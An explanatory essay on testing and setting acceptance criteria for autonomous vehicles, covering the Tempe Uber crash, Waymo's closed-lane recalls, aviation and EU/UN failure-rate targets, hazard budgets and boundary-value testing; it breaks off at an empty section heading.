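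A model can also get the right answers from a misleading cue. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. It would do well on even a large test set if the bears were also pictured in snow. To expose the flaw, a tester has to deliberately include images that break the link, such as a bear on grass or a dog in snow. Koopman attributes the trouble with yellow clothing to a similar cue, where a model trained without examples of yellow raincoats learns to classify anything yellow as a road sign.

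Sometimes every object is familiar and only the combination is new. Koopman compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed sign, and the vehicle should stop, let her cross and drive on. In the other, a construction worker holds the sign, and the vehicle should stay stopped until the worker turns it to "slow". Counting people, poles and signs in the training data wouldn't reveal that one of these combinations was missing.

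The last kind of flaw is a missing requirement. For example, an engineer could easily specify "obey hand signals" without stating how long a signal lasts. If a police officer signals a car to stop and a passing truck then hides the officer, a human driver knows that the signal still applies, but the specification doesn't cover that case. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars over a related problem in November 2026, after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. That brief description could mean that a requirement was missing or that the software failed to meet an adequate one.

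### Two planted faults

A calculation shows how differently the two kinds of flaw respond to testing. Suppose someone plants two faults in the shuttle.

The first flaw is in the code that passes the speed to the braking model. The code divides the range from 0 to 60 km/h into 1,000 steps, rounds the speed up to the next step and stores only the last three digits of the step number. Step 1,000 is stored as 000, so the model receives a speed of zero whenever the actual speed is above 59.94 km/h, which is the top 0.1% of the range.

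The second flaw is in the detector, which mistakes a person carrying a large mirror for empty road. One pedestrian encounter in a million involves such a person.

If each random test has probability p of triggering a fault, the probability that at least one of n tests triggers it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 speeds drawn evenly from the range, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 1,000 encounters drawn from normal operation, it is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%.

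| Test | Speed fault | Mirror fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random tests | Found with probability 63% | Found with probability 0.1% |
| One test at 60 km/h with an ordinary pedestrian | Found | No information |
| One test at 30 km/h with a mirror | No information | Found |

The test at 60 km/h finds the speed fault by design, provided it runs the real pre-processing code and the oracle detects the late braking. A test at 59.9 km/h would miss it. Neither test gives any information about mirrors, no matter how often the tester repeats it.

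The mirror test is just as decisive, but someone has to think of it, because mirrors probably aren't on anyone's list, whereas the number 60 is in the specification. The mirror fault is common enough to matter. The 500-shuttle fleet from the earlier example has 120,000 pedestrian encounters a day and would come across a mirror about every eight days.

The 63% figure depends on drawing speeds evenly. The real shuttle drives at its top speed on most trips. If it spends just 1% of its time at that speed, testing 1,000 moments drawn from normal operation will almost certainly reveal the speed fault. Random testing is therefore weakest for limits that the system seldom reaches.

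### The Tempe crash

Real failures are harder to sort. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

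The car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), as Uber allowed testing on city streets, at night and at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). Its speed of 44 to 45 mph was also a boundary condition, but nothing suggests that the ODD's speed limit contributed to the failure. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | System's label | Predicted path or response |
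|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
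| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system holds off emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

At least three flaws contributed, including a missing concept or requirement. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It qualifies this elsewhere, explaining that the system might predict a mid-block crossing for someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, but the system never classified this woman as one.

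The second flaw was unstable switching at a behaviour boundary. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the pedestrian was moving sideways. To reveal this, a tester would have needed to keep an object that the system found hard to classify, such as a person walking beside a bicycle, moving for several seconds. A test with one pedestrian and one clear label wouldn't have shown it.

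The third was at the boundary between collisions the car could avoid and those it couldn't. The system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle comes into view 43 metres ahead, the car brakes and stops in time. If the obstacle is 41 metres ahead, the system treats the situation as an emergency and delays braking for one second, while the car travels 20 metres. It then slows gradually, because the designers had ruled out maximum braking when it would only soften an impact. Unless the human operator intervenes, the car hits the obstacle at close to 45 mph.

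One test on each side of 42 metres would have exposed that jump. The software was following its design, so the jump wasn't a coding mistake. Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and it relied on the operator to handle emergencies.

The crash was probably avoidable. At the recorded speeds, the car could have stopped in time without exceeding its own braking limits if it had started braking at least about two seconds before impact. By then it had been tracking the woman for more than three seconds. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with the car's factory-fitted emergency braking active, though this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed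 ideal sensors.

Whether this was an edge case is harder to settle. People cross city streets mid-block every day, which points to a design omission rather than a rare input, but a person pushing a bicycle across an unmarked stretch at night is less common. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but without a count of similar crossings, nobody can say how common they were. The timeline records the labels the system assigned but not its training data, so it can't show whether a shortage of examples caused the labels to switch.

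The software's flaws only partly explain the death. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times on three days in spring 2026. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car did so on 11 April and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix, after passing ramp-closure signs. Seven more drove in between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May.

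Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". More examples of closures might fix the first flaw. The second could occur even if a car recognised every cone, because it concerns which of two hazards the car should avoid, so testing for it requires combining a closure with another hazard. Waymo attributed the six Phoenix entries to failed recognition but didn't say which explanation applied to each of the seven Bay Area entries. The filing's field for the cause is blank.

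Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so the five entries on 19 April may be one failure repeated five times. A tester who counted 13 independent failures could overestimate the number of different flaws.

Waymo finished updating the software on 29 June but reported eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and three days later three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. (Its cars also continued to have trouble with stopped school buses after a fix.) The second closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company reported no collisions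 or injuries from these events.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing recurrent incursions that earlier fixes hadn't stopped. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The two descriptions could both be accurate. Eleven entries in 40 days, or one every three or four days, is clearly recurrent, but if the fleet passed 100,000 closures correctly in the same period, the failure rate would be only about one in 9,000. Settling the matter would require a count of the closures the cars handled properly.

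A closed lane isn't an edge case, even if the cars very rarely fail to handle one. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* calls construction zones "a daily feature of American freeways". Under the sorting procedure, the April entries look like a coverage gap or a failure to learn from the examples the cars had, and only Waymo's training data could show which. Waymo attributes the autumn entries to "unusual circumstances", a phrase too vague to test. If Waymo means a rare layout of cones, some of those entries may have been edge cases.

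The diagnosis also depends on Waymo's ODD, which the June recall filing doesn't mention. If the ODD excludes closed lanes, a car that enters one has failed to detect the edge of its ODD, and the right tests have the car approach the first cone from both the open lane and the closed one. If the ODD includes construction zones, the right tests cover many different layouts.

An incident on 6 November is more plausibly an edge case. Police on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them, and a Waymo car tried to pass, briefly driving onto the shoulder. Slow vehicles, police cars and free space to one side are all ordinary on a freeway, and drivers often pass slow vehicles, but this combination meant that the car had to stay behind.

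## Setting the failure rate a system must meet

Suppose Waymo's cars did enter one of every 9,000 closed lanes they encountered. To judge whether that is acceptable, an assessor needs an acceptance criterion, the stated level of risk or performance that a system must meet before anyone uses it. To derive one that a tester can check, engineers sort failures by how much harm they cause, set a tolerable rate for the worst ones, divide that rate among the hazards, and convert each hazard's share into an allowed probability of failure per encounter.

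### Aviation's one in a billion

The best-known targets are for large passenger aircraft. Regulators sort "failure conditions", the harmful states that one or more faults can produce, by their worst effect. The table gives the limits in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| Severity | Effect on people | Highest average probability per flight hour |
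|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* explains the rough reasoning behind the last figure, one in a billion. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Nobody could check a design against that total without first analysing every system on the aircraft, so the regulators assumed, "arbitrarily" in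 EASA's word, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the target, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

One in a billion is therefore one catastrophic failure condition's share of the total allowed rate, and it depends on the guess that an aircraft has 100 such conditions. An aircraft with 1,000, each just under its limit, would suffer a catastrophic failure about once every million hours, ten times the target rate. If a manufacturer can't practicably get one condition down to 10⁻⁹, EASA lets it meet a limit on the total instead. The manufacturer must use well-proven design methods, analyse each condition formally, and show that the rates of all the catastrophic conditions add up to about 10⁻⁷ or less.

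The FAA is more cautious, saying that the numbers are not accident-rate goals. It keeps them because aircraft designed with them, together with fail-safe design, have proved acceptably safe in service. It also treats them as approximate because component data is imprecise, so a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

Meeting the number isn't enough to pass, however. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, the FAA won't accept a calculation that puts its probability at one in a billion. With narrow exceptions, a single failure must not cause a catastrophe. The FAA also limits hidden faults, because an aircraft with one could fly for weeks with only one more fault needed to cause a catastrophe. When a catastrophe takes two faults and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability that the hidden fault is present must not exceed 1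 in 1,000. In one of the FAA's worked examples, the two faults have a combined probability of exactly one in a billion, but the design fails because the hidden fault's probability is 4 in 1,000.

### Random faults and built-in mistakes

These calculations suit parts that wear out. Engineers can't predict when a particular pump will fail, but they can estimate how often pumps fail from the records of thousands of similar ones. A design mistake is present in every copy from the start and causes problems whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. The FAA restricts its probabilities to "statistically controllable" contributors. For mistakes in requirements, design and code, both regulators rely on development assurance rather than a calculated failure rate. Under development assurance, checks on the development process are stricter when the possible failure is worse.

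A trained model's blind spots are more like design mistakes than mechanical wear. The draft aviation standard for machine learning doesn't yet cover functions in the last two rows of the table.

Standards for ground-based systems divide the problem in much the same way. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, the lowest level allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, and the highest between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. ISO 26262, the equivalent for road vehicles, sets a target below 10⁻⁸ an hour at its strictest level. Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware failures. Both standards address software mistakes by prescribing development methods instead. A supplier can therefore truthfully quote 10⁻⁸ an hour for the computer that runs a pedestrian detector without showing how often the detector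 misses people.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) identifies two more gaps in ISO 26262. Developers rate each hazard by its severity, its exposure and how easily someone could control the situation, but control is hard to rate when there is no driver. They then reduce the risk from each hazard separately, and the standard doesn't explicitly require them to add up the remaining risks. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends doing so. ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as those caused by a sensor's limited range or an incomplete requirement.

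A blind spot can still have a failure rate, because the situations that trigger it occur more or less at random. For example, at 20 pedestrians an hour, the planted mirror fault would cause one failure in 50,000 hours. For learned components, the useful quantities are how often the system encounters such situations and how likely it is to fail in each one, and neither appears in a table of hardware failure rates.

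### The EU's footnote

The European Commission's regulation gives only one figure for the total risk that a driverless vehicle must stay within, and it is in a footnote. The Commission suggests there that manufacturers could consider an "indicative aggregated" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, where "aggregated" means covering all hazards together. It based this figure on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

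The figure isn't a binding limit. A manufacturer may use another metric, but it must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Its March 2026 amendment left both the footnote and the definition unchanged.

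The EU figure matches aviation's 10⁻⁷, but it counts deaths, while aviation counts only catastrophic failures caused by the aircraft's systems, each of which might kill hundreds of people. The footnote is also unclear about whether a death counts if a speeding driver rams a stationary shuttle from behind. Including such deaths could matter a great deal at rates this low.

For the fleet of 500 shuttles, each running 12 hours a day, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means about one death every four and a half years. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles. At an average of 30 mph, that is three or four deaths per ten million hours, so the EU figure is about a third of the US rate.

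The choice of comparison can matter as much as the figure. Koopman and Widen note that mass transit is far safer than human-driven cars. If the shuttle replaces a bus between the station and the hospital, it could be as safe as a good car driver and still put its passengers at more risk than the bus did.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, adopted Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 for automated driving. They take a different approach from the EU footnote. According to a session report on UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative described the drafts as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

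A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The law firm Sidley calls it the "center of gravity" of the draft global technical regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems. To be acceptably safe, a system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

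That standard is easy to defend in public but hard to turn into a number. Accident statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the death rate of competent and careful ones has to be estimated. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per hour as average ones, a manufacturer that uses the average has set its permitted death rate twice as high as it should be. The safety case at least records the estimate, so an authority can challenge it. But two authorities could accept quite different levels of risk under the same wording.

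Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. Under the treaty notice of 30 July 2026, the parties to the underlying agreement have until 30 January 2027 to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation counts as adopted, and enters into force, unless more than one-fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put entry into force about a month after the June vote, which doesn't match the notice.

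GTR No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement, under which countries write the rules into their own law. The session reports on UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) show how countries might do this. China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft but more detailed, while the US representative planned to put the draft out for public comment.

GlobalAutoRegs lists a September 2026 paper in which the United Kingdom identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Where a requirement has no assessment provision, the assessor has to decide what counts as a pass.

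Deaths are too rare to give early warning, so monitoring needs other measures. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research, also on GlobalAutoRegs, on measures that might show danger sooner. In a set of recorded drives that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A manufacturer could track such a measure from the first week of service, but it is of little use for detecting hazards unrelated to following distance, such as a missed pedestrian.

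### A budget for the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer adopts the EU's 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as its total. It gives each hazard a share, estimates how often the hazard arises and how often a failure there kills someone, and divides:

allowed failure probability = share ÷ (encounters per hour × deaths per failure)

One hazard is a car running a red light across the shuttle's path. If this hazard is allotted 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, arises once per 100 hours and causes one death per ten failures, the shuttle's allowed probability of mishandling it is 10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.01 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵, or one such car in 100,000.

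The rest of the budget could look like this, with invented exposures and severities.

| Hazard | Share (deaths per hour) | Exposure | Deaths per failure | Allowed failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 an hour | 1 in 100 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Car running a red light | 10⁻⁸ | Once in 100 hours | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Flooded dip | 10⁻⁸ | Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻² |
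| 1,000 listed rare hazards, taken together | 10⁻⁸ | Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hardware faults | 10⁻⁸ | Continuous | Depends on the part | Set per hour instead |
| Hazards nobody has listed | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody can calculate one |

The shares needn't be equal. Pedestrians get three times as much as floods here because the shuttle meets so many of them that even a very good detector will use up much of the budget. An equal split would be simpler, but it would give some hazards larger allowances than they need and others targets nobody could meet.

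In the earlier example, the shuttle mishandled half of all flooded dips and one pedestrian in 10,000. Its failure rate is 50 times what this budget allows for floods and nearly 700 times what it allows for pedestrians. The pedestrian failures alone would kill someone every 50,000 hours, a rate 200 times the entire budget. Most of the engineering effort should therefore go into ordinary crossings, even though the detector already gets 99.99% of them right.

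The results are only as good as the estimates behind them. If red-light runners are ten times as common as the manufacturer thinks, the allowed probability falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. Deaths per failure is usually the hardest number to pin down, because it depends on speed, on the victim's age and on whether the other party gets out of the way. (Whether any amount of testing could confirm a figure like 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ is a separate problem.)

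### A thousand rare hazards

The fourth row of the table treats the rare hazards as a group. A manufacturer that budgets them one at a time can allow far too high a failure probability. Suppose each hazard arises once per million hours and half of the system's failures to handle it are fatal. If each hazard gets its own budget of 10⁻⁸, the formula allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.000001 × 0.5), or 2%.

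This looks reasonable for any one hazard, which the fleet of 500 shuttles would meet about twice a year and mishandle about once in 23 years. But a thousand such hazards, each using its full share, would cause 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour, a hundred times the whole budget. The fleet would kill about 22 people a year, nearly always in a situation it had never mishandled before, so investigators could honestly conclude each time that the cause was a freak event.

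In a heavy-tailed distribution, very many kinds of event are each very rare but together common enough to matter. A heavy tail of hazards therefore splits the failure budget into very small shares. Sharing 10⁻⁸ among all thousand hazards leaves each with 10⁻¹¹, and the allowed failure probability drops from 2% to 0.002%, or one in 50,000. The calculation depends on the number of hazards as well as their severity, which is why aviation had to guess how many there were, and assumed 100.

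Hazards on a street are harder to anticipate than those an aircraft faces. Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can find and fix enough hazards before release if the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail, although ISO 21448 is based on the assumption that they will. The last row of the table allows only 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour for the hazards they miss. If the shuttle fails on every unlisted hazard and half of those failures kill someone, that allowance covers one such encounter in about 17 million hours. The fleet would have to operate for more than seven years between encounters.

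A sensible default response lets the system tolerate more frequent surprises. If the shuttle slows down whenever it can't interpret a scene, and this is enough in 999 surprises out of 1,000, the same allowance permits a surprise about every 17,000 hours, or roughly one every three days across the fleet. Making that default work well will probably help a developer more than adding another hundred items to the list.

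### Why a limit needs its own requirement

The allowance for pedestrians is an average over everyone the shuttle meets, so, like average accuracy, it can be met by a system that always fails in some rare condition. Suppose one pedestrian in ten million steps out while the shuttle is at its declared limits for both speed and rain, 60 km/h and 2.5 mm an hour, and the shuttle fails to detect every one of these pedestrians but detects everyone else. Its average failure probability is 10⁻⁷, which is below the allowed 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

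The allowance assumed that one failure in 100 is fatal, which may be reasonable on slow streets where people can get out of the way. If half of the people hit at 60 km/h die, these failures cause 20 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.5 = 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, ten times the budget for all hazards. The average understated the risk because the failures were concentrated where they do the most harm, at the top of a speed range that is quite likely to occur.

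Splitting the pedestrian row by speed and rainfall would correct the sum, but only for the present route. An operator who reads "60 km/h in rain of up to 2.5 mm" can reasonably send shuttles out in those conditions every day. A second route along a fast road in a rainy valley could raise the exposure tenfold. A manufacturer that relies on the condition being rare has in effect declared the wrong limit, and should either fix the detector or lower the permitted speed in rain.

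Aviation rules prevent this kind of averaging in several ways. If a failure matters only during one phase of flight, the FAA wants it to meet the target in that phase. For example, a landing system might have a 10⁻⁸ probability of failing catastrophically on each landing. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that would be 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. But the FAA divides by one hour whatever the length of the flight, so the figure stays at 10⁻⁸, ten times the target.

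The FAA also usually assigns a probability of 1 to encountering a condition that the aircraft is designed for, such as very poor visibility during landing. A manufacturer therefore can't argue that its landing system may be less reliable in fog because fog is uncommon. Similarly, EASA requires manufacturers to assume that flight controls could jam anywhere in the normal flight envelope, from take-off to landing.

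Some requirements in the European Commission's driving rules set no failure rate. On urban and rural roads, a fully automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. A single repeatable collision at 58 km/h breaks this requirement, however good the vehicle's record at lower speeds. The rule for road users who cut in works the same way.

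No one can demonstrate that a learned detector never fails anywhere in the range, so a manufacturer needs a cap on the failure probability in each part of the range, as well as on the average. It can calculate the cap by assuming, as the FAA does, that the condition is certain. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on the fast road once every ten hours. If it always rained at the limit and the shuttle always drove at 60 km/h there, the pedestrian share would allow a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.1 × 0.5), or 6 × 10⁻⁷. The shuttle that detects no pedestrians in those conditions meets the requirement on the average but exceeds the cap by a factor of more than a million.

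### Totals and who bears the risk

Total deaths can fall while the risk to some people rises. Koopman and Widen imagine automated driving that halves road deaths overall but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. As an invented example, suppose 100 people die each year on a city's roads, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot. After automation, 10 die in vehicles and 40 on foot. There are 50 fewer deaths a year, but a resident who never rides in a car is twice as likely to be killed on the road.

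The same thing can happen within a single line of the shuttle's budget. In the earlier test data, wheelchair users in the rain made up 200 of every million cases. If all of the shuttle's pedestrian failures on its route to the hospital involved them, it could meet the allowed 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ while missing about one in 1,300 of them, which is 5,000 times the average risk.

Counting only collisions misses some risks. A vehicle that stops in its lane whenever it is unsure will have fewer collisions, but it may block an ambulance. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, according to Koopman and Widen, although nobody has definitively shown that any of them harmed someone. Eleven were near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district, which raises a concern about fairness. But the count alone can't show whether the robotaxis behaved worse there,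 because the district also has some of the most emergency calls in the country.

Koopman and Widen conclude that developers should treat safety as a set of constraints, with limits on patterns of harm as well as on the amount. They would allow a limit on total risk as one of the constraints, but object to using it as the only one.

There is still a good case for using the total. In the invented city, a rule against raising any group's risk would keep the system off the road, which would save 20 pedestrians a year but lead to the deaths of 70 people in vehicles. The rule could also block almost any new technology, because pedestrians can be divided into children, wheelchair users, people in dark clothing and so on, and the technology will be worse for at least one of these groups. Only a total includes the combined risk from many rare hazards that each look acceptable alone.

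The European Commission combines these approaches. Its definition of unreasonable risk refers to the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users, which is a total. But it also forbids manufacturers from putting the protection of occupants ahead of that of people outside the vehicle. A system that made its passengers safer by braking less sharply for pedestrians could meet the requirement on overall risk and still break this rule.

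For the shuttle, the two approaches rarely conflict, because the manufacturer can usually fix the problem. Failing to detect wheelchair users in the rain is a coverage gap that a few weeks of filming might close. A reasonable rule would first require the shuttle to meet the total, then cap the risk to each group that the manufacturer can identify in advance at no more than that group's risk from human drivers. If the shuttle exceeded a cap, the manufacturer would have to fix the cause or restrict the service, for example by not running in the rain.

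The decision is hardest when a system saves many lives overall and nobody can fix or restrict it without losing most of that benefit. A strict cap on its failure rate would then lead to many more deaths, and I don't think a formula can settle whether to impose one.

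## Testing at the limits of the declared operating range

A cap on the failure probability in each part of a range is of little use unless someone tests the ends of the range, which the system may seldom reach in ordinary service. Software testers have a standard method for this, called boundary-value analysis. For a system with an operational design domain (ODD), it has six steps:

1. List the parameters and the limits of each.
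2. Divide each range into classes of values that should produce the same behaviour.
3. Choose test points on each limit and just to either side of it.
4. Decide which values of different parameters to test together.
5. Write down the correct response to each test before running it.
6. Run each test several times.

### From limits to test points

The list of parameters can start from the conditions that the European Commission requires a driverless vehicle to be able to recognise, including rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, road markings and road category. Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer declares six numerical parameters.

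| Parameter | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Rain | 0 mm an hour | 2.5 mm an hour |
| Visibility | 150 m | 10 km |
| Light | 5 lux | 100,000 lux |
| Road gradient | −8% | 8% |
| Passenger load | 0 kg | 1,500 kg |

The tester invented the 10 km bound, since visibility in clear air has no upper limit. Neate, in *Boundary Value Analysis*, calls such values artificial bounds and warns that choosing them arbitrarily can give messy results. The shuttle's ODD also requires all its cameras to work, but a yes-or-no condition has no values near a limit, so the tester tries both values. York University's lecture slides *Boundary Value Testing* (2011) list such variables among those the method handles badly.

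Some ranges have further limits inside them. If the shuttle switches on its headlights below 50 lux, its camera receives quite different images at 49 and 51 lux, so the range has two classes and 50 lux is another limit to test. Car makers often draw these classes as a tree, with a branch for each parameter and a smaller branch for each class. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that ODDs are too complex for tree-like structures. The classes are also partly guesswork for a trained model, because no specification lists where its behaviour changes.

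For whole numbers, the test points are obvious. Hiroshima University's *How many test cases are enough?* gives the example of a shop that delivers free on orders of ¥100 or more, which the tester checks with orders of ¥99, ¥100 and ¥101. For a shuttle with a rain limit of 2.5 mm, the points depend on how the tester delivers the input. On a bench, where the tester feeds numbers straight into the software, 2.49, 2.50 and 2.51 mm can reveal a mistyped limit. On a track with sprinklers, a shuttle that estimates rain to within 0.5 mm can't distinguish those three rates. The correct response there is clear at rates just below 2.0 and just above 3.0 mm, and a test at 2.5 mm shows what the shuttle does when its estimate could fall on either side of the limit.

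Readings that look impossible, such as −0.1 mm of rain, also need bench tests, because a faulty sensor can report them and a sprinkler can't reproduce them.

### How many combinations to run

The basic scheme in the York University slides uses five values of each parameter: the minimum, slightly above it, a normal value, slightly below the maximum, and the maximum. The tester changes one parameter at a time and keeps the others at their normal values. With n parameters this takes 4n + 1 tests, four for each parameter and one with every parameter at its normal value. Adding a value just outside each end of the range raises the total to 6n + 1.

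The last column of the table shows the counts for a real system with 14 parameters. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a model that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight measurements, each with its own permitted range.

| Scheme | Formula | 6 parameters | 14 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five values, one parameter at a time | 4n + 1 | 25 | 57 |
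| The same, plus values just outside | 6n + 1 | 37 | 85 |
| Five values in every combination | 5ⁿ | 15,625 | 6.1 billion |
| Seven values in every combination | 7ⁿ | 117,649 | 678 billion |

At one test a second, 6.1 billion tests would take 193 years.

The small number of test cases depends on the assumption that failures rarely come from two faults at once. This is reasonable for slips like typing < instead of ≤, but weaker for a camera, because rain and darkness both reduce contrast, and a detector that works in either can fail when they coincide. Changing one parameter at a time never tests two at their limits together. York University suggests that testers use their judgement to pick special cases instead of running every combination, which finds few bugs for the number of tests involved.

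Pairwise selection is a cheaper way to cover combinations. The tester chooses a set of tests in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of each other parameter. Three parameters with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Speed | Rain | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | None | Day |
| 30 km/h | 2.5 mm | Dark |
| 60 km/h | None | Dark |
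| 60 km/h | 2.5 mm | Day |

The number of tests saved by covering every pair of values, instead of every combination, grows quickly as parameters are added. Six parameters with five values each have 375 pairs of values, and a well-known arrangement covers all of them in 25 tests. Changing one parameter at a time also takes 25 tests but covers only 135 pairs.

When a pairwise test fails, the cause is harder to find because several values were unusual at once. Pairwise tests can also miss combinations of three values. The four tests above never combine 60 km/h, 2.5 mm of rain and darkness, which is probably the hardest case, so the tester should add it by hand. Values outside the ODD don't belong in the pairwise set, because if the shuttle stops for heavy rain, the tester learns nothing about the steep hill in the same test. This gives the shuttle 37 tests, 25 pairwise ones inside the ODD and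 12 one-at-a-time ones outside it, plus a few hand-picked corner cases.

### Limits that depend on each other

These schemes all assume that the ODD is rectangular, meaning that each parameter's limits stay the same whatever values the others take. Neate shows what goes wrong when they don't, using a program that takes a date and returns the next one. The day runs from 1 to 31 and the month from 1 to 12, but the last valid day depends on the month. The 13 standard tests include 31 June, which is invalid, and none is near the end of February, where leap years make mistakes likely. Running all 125 combinations still misses 28 and 29 February, because the five values for the day are 1, 2, 15, 30 and 31.

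Suppose a manufacturer declares a top speed that falls linearly from 60 km/h on a dry day to 45 km/h in 2.5 mm of rain. The one-at-a-time scheme tests 60 km/h with a normal rainfall of 1.25 mm. The limit at that rainfall is 52.5 km/h, so the test is outside the ODD, and a tester who expects normal driving has recorded the wrong expected result.

*DSpec2Test* (2026), a tool that generates tests from formal specifications, avoids such conflicts by pinning one variable to its limit and leaving the others free. If it pinned the speed at 60 km/h, it would have to choose zero rainfall, the only permitted value. This keeps the test valid but doesn't check the slope of the limit. The tester needs the older method of ON and OFF points to check that. The ON points, 57 km/h at 0.5 mm and 48 km/h at 2.0 mm, are exactly on the limit, and the OFF point, 53.5 km/h at 1.25 mm, is just over it.

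### Expected responses and repeat runs

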